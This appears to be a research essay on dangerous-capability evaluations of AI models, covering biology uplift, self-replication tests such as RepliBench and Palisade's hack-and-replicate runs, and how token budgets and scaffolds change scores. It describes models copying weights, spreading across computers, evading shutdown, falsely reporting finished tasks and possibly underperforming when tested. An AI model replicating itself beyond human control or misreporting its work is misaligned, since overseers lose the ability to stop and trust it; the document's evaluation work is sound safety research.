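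Trained biologists can get more out of the same model because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already have the bench skills. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a DNA cloning procedure by a factor of 79. Active Site's participants had access to GPT-5 for the last weeks of the trial, but the help they got from models was especially poor for cloning.

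The figure of 79 describes how well one harmless procedure worked, not how many more experts can do something dangerous with AI than without it. A controlled trial could measure that, but according to METR's essay, it would be substantially harder to run than a trial with beginners. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. As a result, the best evidence on uplift concerns beginners, who are likely to be the last people AI helps.

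### Planning and new ideas

Someone who knows the facts still has to plan the experiments before doing the physical work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this ability with 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent received the results available at the time and had to commit to the next step. The researchers then graded each choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

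The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. A laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one, so the scores may understate the agents' ability somewhat, but the effect of the hints suggests a real weakness in planning.

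Lee and colleagues at RAND found a similar gap when they tested whether agents can use specialised biology software. According to *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, which summarises their report, many models chose the right tool about 80% of the time when asked directly, but less often when the same question came up in a realistic workflow. When agents failed to operate the tools, the cause was usually a mistake in handling data or working independently, rather than a lack of biological knowledge.

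Developers have started to test these abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests that OpenAI used on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In one, the model is given a hypothesis and estimates how likely an experiment is to support it. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Another measures whether a model can invent new methods for predicting biological properties, with accuracy and novelty graded separately. OpenAI treats both tests as exploratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a new benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI introduced it because tests that use charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

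OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might when looking for dangerous ideas. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found high scores on its biology benchmarks but no distinct step change from earlier models.

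Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has argued that this ability may arrive in stages. In *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure* (2025), he tested models on a newly identified biological threat shortly before a report made it public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Biologists who didn't know about the threat predicted its consequences no better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with a web search. The model reasoned correctly when one of the report's authors guided it, but a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, failed even with that guidance.

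Esvelt distinguishes four stages according to how much the user has to contribute:

1. The model can't reason about the threat even when someone who knows about it asks the questions.
2. It reasons correctly, but only with guidance from someone who already knows about the threat.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who didn't know about it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone without training.

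He placed Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. The third and fourth stages are predictions. The experiment was very small, with ten biologists using the model and two using only the web, and it covered a single threat. But testers could use the idea by keeping a few threats secret and testing each new model on them. If a model succeeded with an informed expert, testers would have a warning before it could inform anyone else.

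The experts' verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it had not clearly reached the third stage, at least with short prompts. The version of Sonnet that Esvelt tested dates from October 2024, so the second and third stages may be more than two years apart. The comparison is tentative because the two tests involved different threats and ways of asking.

### How far apart the thresholds are

The spread of difficulty in biology looks wide. Models probably passed the average virologist on written troubleshooting between mid-2024 and January 2025, but Active Site's trial found no large benefit for beginners in the summer of 2025. Models therefore reach the threshold for substantial help at the bench at least half a year to a year after the written one. The gap could be much longer, and only a trial with newer models can show whether they have passed the bench threshold. Models were still clearly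 weak at planning in September 2026, although the written test had become far too easy for them by then.

Trials are too slow for tracking this threshold closely. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running Active Site's trial, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. SecureBio delivered preliminary benchmark results on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access to it. METR's essay recommends running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean, and building safeguards before a trial proves them necessary. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025, before Active Site's trial began.

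Even frequent trials with beginners would give late warning of the danger from experts. Someone who already has the bench skills needs a model only for the knowledge or planning they lack, so a less capable model can be dangerous in their hands. The same is true of an amateur who can get others to do the physical work. Turner quotes Rodriguez and colleagues' advice that if tacit knowledge is an insurmountable barrier, attention should shift towards insiders and towards AI agents that misuse commercial or automated laboratories. These are alternative routes to the same harm, and any one of them would be enough to cause it.

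OpenAI has begun to test one of these routes. In a simulation by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms without human guidance. The simulated laboratory was automated and well equipped, and the model had to operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern.

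## Tests of whether a model can copy and sustain itself

A model capable of autonomous replication could keep copies of itself running on computers outside its developer's control, so nobody could stop it by switching off one machine. AISI's *RepliBench*, which introduced a benchmark for this ability in April 2025, lists four components:

- obtaining a copy of the weights (the model's parameters)
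- obtaining money or computing power
- installing and running the copy on a new machine
- persisting, which means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control

A model needs all four, so the ability arrives only when capability passes the highest of their thresholds.

### The first tests

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in 2023, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Their definition of self-replication left out stealing the weights because they wanted a level of ability below which a model would be safe even if someone had already leaked or stolen it.

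Researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and the researchers thought the hardest were nearly as difficult as replication. The agents solved only the easiest tasks. The researchers chose tasks with different obstacles so that improvement in a single skill would not raise all the scores at once. That should make the first warning sign appear earlier, but with 12 tasks, each success moves the overall score by about 8 percentage points.

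The team concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but did not rule it out for the next generation. A model trained with 100 times the effective computing power might be able to do it, and the team thought only tests during its training could give good assurance that it couldn't. Further training within a generation could also make a difference. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than a pre-release version.

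Google DeepMind published its own dangerous-capability tests in 2024. The *RepliBench* page on TakeoverBench, a site that tracks such benchmarks, notes that both suites contain only a few replication tasks, which makes progress hard to measure.

### RepliBench and its trend

RepliBench is larger, with 20 task families. (AISI reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another.) AISI designed the benchmark by splitting the whole ability into the parts it requires, then splitting those further until each was small enough to test.

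Of the seven models AISI tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest variants. These scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt is enough for a score of 50%. Scoring this way is sensible for catching early signs of a capability, but a model trying to copy itself in the real world may not get ten tries at a step that attracts attention.

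Models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well. They had trouble getting past realistic protections around the weights and setting up copies that would keep running. All of them failed the identity check, a simple version of what banks require from new customers. Models sometimes failed other tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability, either reporting that they had finished when they had taken no action or refusing to continue after recognising that the environment was simulated.

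AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.12 a month, compared with 0.48 for FrontierMath Tier 4 and 0.25 for the Remote Labor Index. At 0.12 a month, going from 10% to 90% success takes about three years.

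Slower general progress in 2023 explains part of the difference. Based on the two speeds Epoch AI measured, its index rose by about 27 points over the same period, which gives these tasks a slope of about 0.12 per point. This is close to GSM8K's slope and well below Tier 4's. The tasks therefore seem to vary widely in difficulty, and their average score gave a long, gradual warning that models would gain the component skills.

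### A high average without the ability

The average is a poor guide to when the whole ability will arrive. AISI also reported the best score on each component in the third quarter of 2025:

| Component | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Running the copy | 46% |
| Persisting | 70% |
| Average | 70% |

Suppose each score is the chance that a model completes that component, and that the four are independent. The chance of completing all of them is then 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. If attempts that succeeded at one component tended to succeed at the others, the chance could be as high as 46%, the score of the weakest component. A model that scored 93% on three components and zero on the fourth would have the same 70% average but could not replicate at all. The best scores may come from different models, in which case no single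 model would do as well as this calculation suggests.

Progress on the weakest component, running the copy, matters most. A perfect score on it would raise the chance of completing all four components from 22% to 47%, while a perfect score on obtaining computing power would raise it to only 26%. If all four components kept improving by 0.12 log-odds a month, the chance of completing them all would reach 50% after about eight months, in spring 2026.

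A component can have its own bottleneck. In April 2025, models did well overall at obtaining resources, but all of them failed the identity check in that component. A component's difficulty also depends on how testers set it up. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay about a study at Fudan University, reports that two fairly weak open models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The trials included no obstacles, whereas some RepliBench tasks require copies on a network of machines, and those copies must be able to replicate in the same way.

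Even the easy version of the task has a threshold that small models don't reach. In one setting of *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), where models already had access to the computers they needed, versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters never replicated. Llama with 405 billion parameters replicated in 80% of trials, and Qwen with 72 billion did so in all of them. As with the early language models, the gap between the sizes is too wide to show how suddenly the ability appeared.

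### Attempts from start to finish

RepliBench tests the components separately, but Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several in one run for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They set up a computer with a simple flaw and asked an agent to break in, install a language model there and get it to answer questions. Because closed models such as Claude have no access to their own weights, they installed an open-weight model instead. The table shows how many attempts by three Claude models reached each stage, excluding refusals.

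| Model | Took control of the computer | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The target was so easy that breaking in was never the obstacle, so a tester who tracked only that stage would have seen no progress. Copying the weights improved one model before complete success did. By Opus 4.5, most of the remaining difficulty was in the last stage, where only 6 of the 26 copies it started gave an answer. If Opus 4.5 had been as good at that stage as Opus 4.6, it would have completed about 60% of its attempts instead of 16%, so most of the jump to 81% came from improvement at that stage.

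A forecast based on the rate of complete successes would have been misleading. The log-odds of that rate rose by 1.2 in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and at that pace the rate would have reached 50% around July 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February. The results by stage were a better guide because they showed that only one large obstacle was left, but Air and colleagues published them in May 2026, after all three models came out.

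OpenAI's models gave even less notice. GPT-5 got into the computer in 45 of 47 attempts but never produced a working copy, and GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its attempts. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 12 of 36. (It also refused 46 times.)

Open-weight models copied their own weights. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 33% of its attempts, the same share as GPT-5.4. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared all the computers and gave only one instruction at the start.

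### Routes around the bottleneck

A model may not need every component in AISI's list, which is an objection to the highest-threshold argument. Air and colleagues' agents used a computer they had broken into, so they needed no money and never faced an identity check. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, that also runs its AI model on the computers it has taken over. Obtaining the weights is also no obstacle if the model is open-weight.

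A human helper can remove the same obstacles. AISI wrote that identity checks would be a significant barrier for models "without human enablers". A person who wanted a model to spread could open the account and pay the bill. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or less than $50 a day.

The objection is therefore right about the identity check, which looked like one of the firmest barriers in 2025. But if a helper provides the weights and the computing power, the model's chance of success in the worked example rises only from 22% to 32% (0.46 × 0.70), because the two remaining components are the ones it is least likely to complete. The helper could also install the first copy, which would leave only persistence, but a model that depends on someone to keep restarting it is not yet replicating autonomously.

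Cheap household devices are another possible source of computing power. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small models' success on individual steps therefore gives some warning before they can do the whole sequence, but perhaps only months.

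In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all 8 simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the researchers had switched off a protection and called the result an upper bound. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also argue that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the model in control ran elsewhere. Speed is also a limit. A 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it would need 74 days to use the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for one short hacking task.

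### Detection and shutdown

Outside a test, a model trying to copy itself would also face people trying to stop it. AISI writes that the model would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, and that AISI's tasks are simplified versions of those actions. In Air and colleagues' tests, the target computers had no defences and the agents knew which one to attack. The researchers think finding suitable computers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether agents could do this.

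Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* similarly say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks even a medium level of monitoring could change the outcome. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, however, believes we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The tests can't settle this disagreement because none included defenders.

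How long a copy must survive depends on how good it is at making others. The number of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before someone shuts it down:

successors per copy = chance of success per attempt × attempts before shutdown

Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At one attempt an hour, a copy that succeeds 6% of the time has to last about 17 hours to replace itself. At 33% it needs about 3 hours, and at 81% a little over one. This assumes that another vulnerable computer is always within reach, which makes replication easier than it may be in practice. Still, the calculation shows that the components are not fully separate, because models need less skill at persisting as they get better at running copies. Faster shutdown by cloud providers raises the level of ability at which replication becomes dangerous.

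RepliBench gave early warning of the ability. AISI published the strong component scores in April 2025, ten months before the release of Opus 4.6, the first model to complete most of Palisade's attempts. The scores also came at least 18 months before any model could sustain itself in the real world, since Anthropic's researchers wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton). The benchmark is less dependable as evidence that models can't replicate. Models were failing identity checks in 2025, but a model can avoid those checks by taking over computers.

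A model that can replicate itself may not try to. AISI had found no evidence by December 2025 that models try to replicate spontaneously, but a person who deliberately releases a model can instruct it to.

Meanwhile, developers have given this ability less weight in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the capability thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI had already moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases when GPT-5.4 first produced working copies in Palisade's test.

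## How much more the same model can do with better testing

Palisade Research excluded refusals when it calculated GPT-5.4's 33% success rate in its replication test. Counting them as failures would have lowered the rate to 15% without any change in the model's ability. Tests can also understate a model's ability for other reasons. The token budget may run out before the model finishes, or the scaffold may lack a tool that the task requires. Testers may allow too few attempts to catch a rare success, or skip further training that a determined user could do. A model may also underperform when it suspects it is being tested.

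### Larger token budgets

In May 2026, AISI could calculate time horizons for the best models only when it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per short hacking task. *More compute, more capability* reports AISI's later estimates with a higher limit, made using a statistical fit that restrains extreme values. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

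The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a human expert. AISI found this on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are usually the closest to a danger threshold. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But tokens aren't the only limit. If they were, a budget 20 times as large would have made the horizons at least 20 times as long, and they grew only six- or sevenfold.

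AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would greatly underestimate how often the model would succeed for an attacker using 50 million.

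The larger budget is affordable. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At that average cost, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600.

Newer models gain the most from extra tokens. Until late 2025, many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger token budget rarely changed the result. The models of November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, and use them well. Larger budgets therefore also make progress look faster. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it is about 2.9 months at the larger one, and the gap between the two measurements widens by about one and a half doublings a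 year.

On its simulated networks, AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports more mixed results on The Last Ones, where three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off early in the attack, and the newer version of Mythos Preview near the end.

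### Where extra tokens and attempts help

The same paper compares the usual budgets of five other benchmarks with much larger ones. The gains are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
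| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testers already give models large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so there was little left to gain. HealthBench is different, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model that gives medical advice has no such check. (The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems.)

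Even in hacking, a larger token budget doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model gained almost nothing from extra tokens on Cybench, although the study tested budgets only up to 5 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with shrinking gains. At the largest budgets, spending the same tokens on fresh attempts would have helped more than continuing.

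Fresh attempts can reveal ability that a single long run doesn't. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results from splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best one. Success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The three benchmarks that require work in a computer environment gained at most 6 points, and newer models generally gained less than older ones.

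Feedback also raises scores. Models that could submit several answers to Humanity's Last Exam improved by 9 points without feedback and by 25 when told whether each answer was right. An attacker usually gets this feedback without extra work, because an exploit either works or doesn't, while someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait days for it.

### Better scaffolds and prompts

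*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions from March 2025 in which AI agents competed with human teams. For the first, the organiser, Palisade Research, chose 20 tasks so that an agent it had built earlier would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The best AI team finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams, and the prize money was only $7,500. One of the four agents that solved 19 had taken about 500 hours to develop, and another had taken 17. A third was Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, with instructions for this kind of competition. The agents may have used different models, so their scaffolds may not explain the whole difference in scores.

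The Claude Code agent solved only 5 of 62 tasks in the second competition, while the best agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the tasks required contact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to handle. Someone who saw only the score could easily have blamed the model instead of the scaffold.

Petrov and Volkov also list earlier tests that greatly underestimated what models could do. Meta had reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory error, but Google's Project Zero then reached 100% on it with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of exercises, researchers raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92% in five weeks. That is a rise of 2.8 in log-odds, slightly more than the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have different slopes. Still, a few weeks of work on a scaffold evidently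 can change a score as much as a new model does.

More instructions don't always help. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports 180 runs of a hacking agent, 45 with each of four amounts of written expert guidance, including none. Without guidance, the agent succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts. The differences in success rate between the four conditions could easily have been chance (P = 0.71), even though the longest guidance used about 60 times as many tokens as the shortest. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate benefit.

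ExploitBench shows that the same change to the test software can help one model and harm another. When Lee and Brumley had the software prompt models to submit partial work, continue or wrap up, GPT-5.5 gained memory access inside the browser engine's sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended about three times as many of its runs early. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but completed slightly fewer exploits.

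GPT-5.5 completed its only exploit in Codex, OpenAI's software. There it gained memory access inside the sandbox on 20 flaws, at a fifth of the cost of the standard set-up. (Based on the benchmark's scoreboard, Cheng and colleagues report two exploits for the only other model to complete any.) None of this brought GPT-5.5 near Mythos Preview. Better set-ups improved its results at the middle stages, where it already had some success, but hardly helped it get past the sandbox.

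### Further training

A user with access to a model's parameters can also train it for a particular task. Epoch AI's 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* tries to compare such training with better prompts, tools and scaffolds. It expresses each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the methods it covers raised scores as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would have. Adapting the model cost less than 10% as much as the original training, and often less than 0.1%, though some methods made each answer up to 100 times as expensive to produce.

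Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the scores of ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. The estimate was about 10 times as much, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. A tester who only lets an existing model think for longer would therefore miss the gain from training.

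### Converting a gap into months

Suppose a larger token budget multiplies a model's time horizon by four, which is two doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, models tested with the smaller budget will take about nine months to reach the level this model has already reached with the larger one.

The effect on warning time can be greater. Suppose the danger threshold is four doublings above the horizon measured with the small budget. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the tester would expect about 19 months of warning. With the larger budget, only two doublings remain. They would take about nine months at the same rate, or less than six if the horizon at that budget doubles every 2.9 months.

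The gaps in the table can be converted to months in the same way. For the two rows that show gains in training compute, the conversion uses a growth rate of tenfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from initial training, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grows faster than that, so the months in those rows are upper limits.

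| Improvement | Gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, one recent model | 6 times the horizon | 12 |
| The same change, best models | 7 times the horizon | 13 |
| More thinking between experiments | 1.38 times the efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reasoning models, 2025 estimate | about 10 times the training compute | 12 |
| Other methods, 2023 estimate | 5 to 30 times the training compute | 8 to 18 |

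*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design machine-learning experiments, found the smallest gap. Making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results increased the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a slight loss to a gain of about 3.4 months. The rows can't be added up, because the methods overlap and a model that already reasons well may gain less from a better scaffold.

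### Tests that overstate ability

A model can also score well without the ability testers want to measure. On ExploitGym, many successful attacks used a flaw other than the assigned one. Counting these attacks would overstate Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting a given flaw by 44%, and GPT-5.5's by 75%. An attacker who just wants to break in would not care which flaw worked, so the right count depends on what the tester wants to know.

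Lee and Brumley searched 615 ExploitBench runs for shortcuts and found 429 submitted exploits that relied on fixed memory addresses. None of these earned credit, because the test reruns each exploit with the memory rearranged. Lee and Brumley could not rule out that models remembered published accounts of the flaws, which OpenAI later suspected GPT-6 Astra had done.

Generous scoring can have a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a run as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't recognise the good answer would not benefit from it.

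Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of their tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the best human expert to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. At the recent pace on this benchmark, a halving equals about three months of progress, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. Undefended ranges like AISI's first two can also overstate ability.

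### How testers can bound the gap

The most useful check is whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures this as

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the paper treats anything below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still above 1 at 50 million tokens. If a model scores 47% with 25 million tokens and 50% with 50 million, the growth is 10 points per tenfold increase. The tester could then report 50% as a lower bound and add that 500 million tokens might bring the score to about 60%. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

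A flat curve limits the gap only for the set-up that was tested. Longer runs hardly changed HealthBench scores, but separate attempts raised them a lot. Testers should therefore try several scaffolds and count a task as within reach if the model solves it in any of them, as Cheng and colleagues did for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Prize competitions can add scaffolds the testers would not have thought of, but may not attract the most skilled teams. Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none accepted, although another joined on its own initiative.

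Refusals need separate treatment. Two models refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn treated those results as missing and found that comparing all models on the other seven tasks made little difference. This approach works for harmless research tasks, but in a test of dangerous abilities the refused tasks may be the most important ones. AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by testing models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

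Testers also have to decide how much effort to assume an attacker would make. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, includes further training and set-ups with several agents, and says testers should extrapolate to the resources of the attackers they are worried about. The review gave the policy 75% on this point because it didn't specify those resources.

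No test at release can measure the effect of methods that people invent later. In 2023, Epoch AI therefore proposed a safety buffer, under which developers would restrict abilities that later improvements are likely to make dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements triple efficiency each year. If they also work on older models, an open-weight model in use for two years would gain a factor of nine, or up to 11 months of progress beyond what testers could have found at release.

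## How much time companies and governments had to respond

A safety buffer helps only if it lasts longer than the response takes. The largest developers have built such buffers into published policies, which list capability levels in advance and the safeguards for each. Models have reached several of these levels since May 2025, so we can compare the time between levels with the time that safeguards, software fixes and laws took.

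### Margins in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a full round of dangerous-capability tests when a model had improved in risky domains as much as it would from four times the training compute, or when six months of better prompts, scaffolds and further training had accumulated. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests within about a month. To keep its existing safeguards, it had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold, even if a moderately resourced group improved it in the following months. If it couldn't show this, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and add stricter safeguards.

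The policy's current version illustrates normal progress with effective compute growing ninefold a year. At that rate,

months for a fourfold increase = 12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6

so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in speed, the fourfold increase would take 3.8 months and would come first instead. With a month for testing, the margin had to cover up to about seven months of progress. For hacking, that is 1.5 doublings at AISI's rate of one every 4.7 months. But the margin did not apply to hacking, for which Anthropic had set no threshold.

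Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Hacking still has no threshold of its own, so if an internal model became much better at hacking without raising either of those two risks, these rules would not require Anthropic to tell anyone.

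Anthropic also loosened the link between a threshold and the response to it, and early warning is less useful if nobody has committed to acting on it. The company now recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, agrees that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

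Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger levels. In spring 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company thought a model from the next few months might reach the danger level, and sped up its work on safeguards. The time between passing an alert threshold and reaching the danger level is not fixed.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cyber if it can either find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the High level can serve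 as a warning to prepare them.

### When models reached the levels

| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stricter biology safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | First model treated as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model treated as High in cyber |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cyber |
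| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Says it has met its threshold for automated AI research |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | Rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cyber |

Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon. It had not shown that the model could do so. Its policy had anticipated "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic would be unable to rule out the risk. The company had published its first such policy in September 2023, so it had 20 months to design the safeguards.

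OpenAI gave the public much less notice in biology. It described its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the High level. The next month, it treated ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer for its user, as High.

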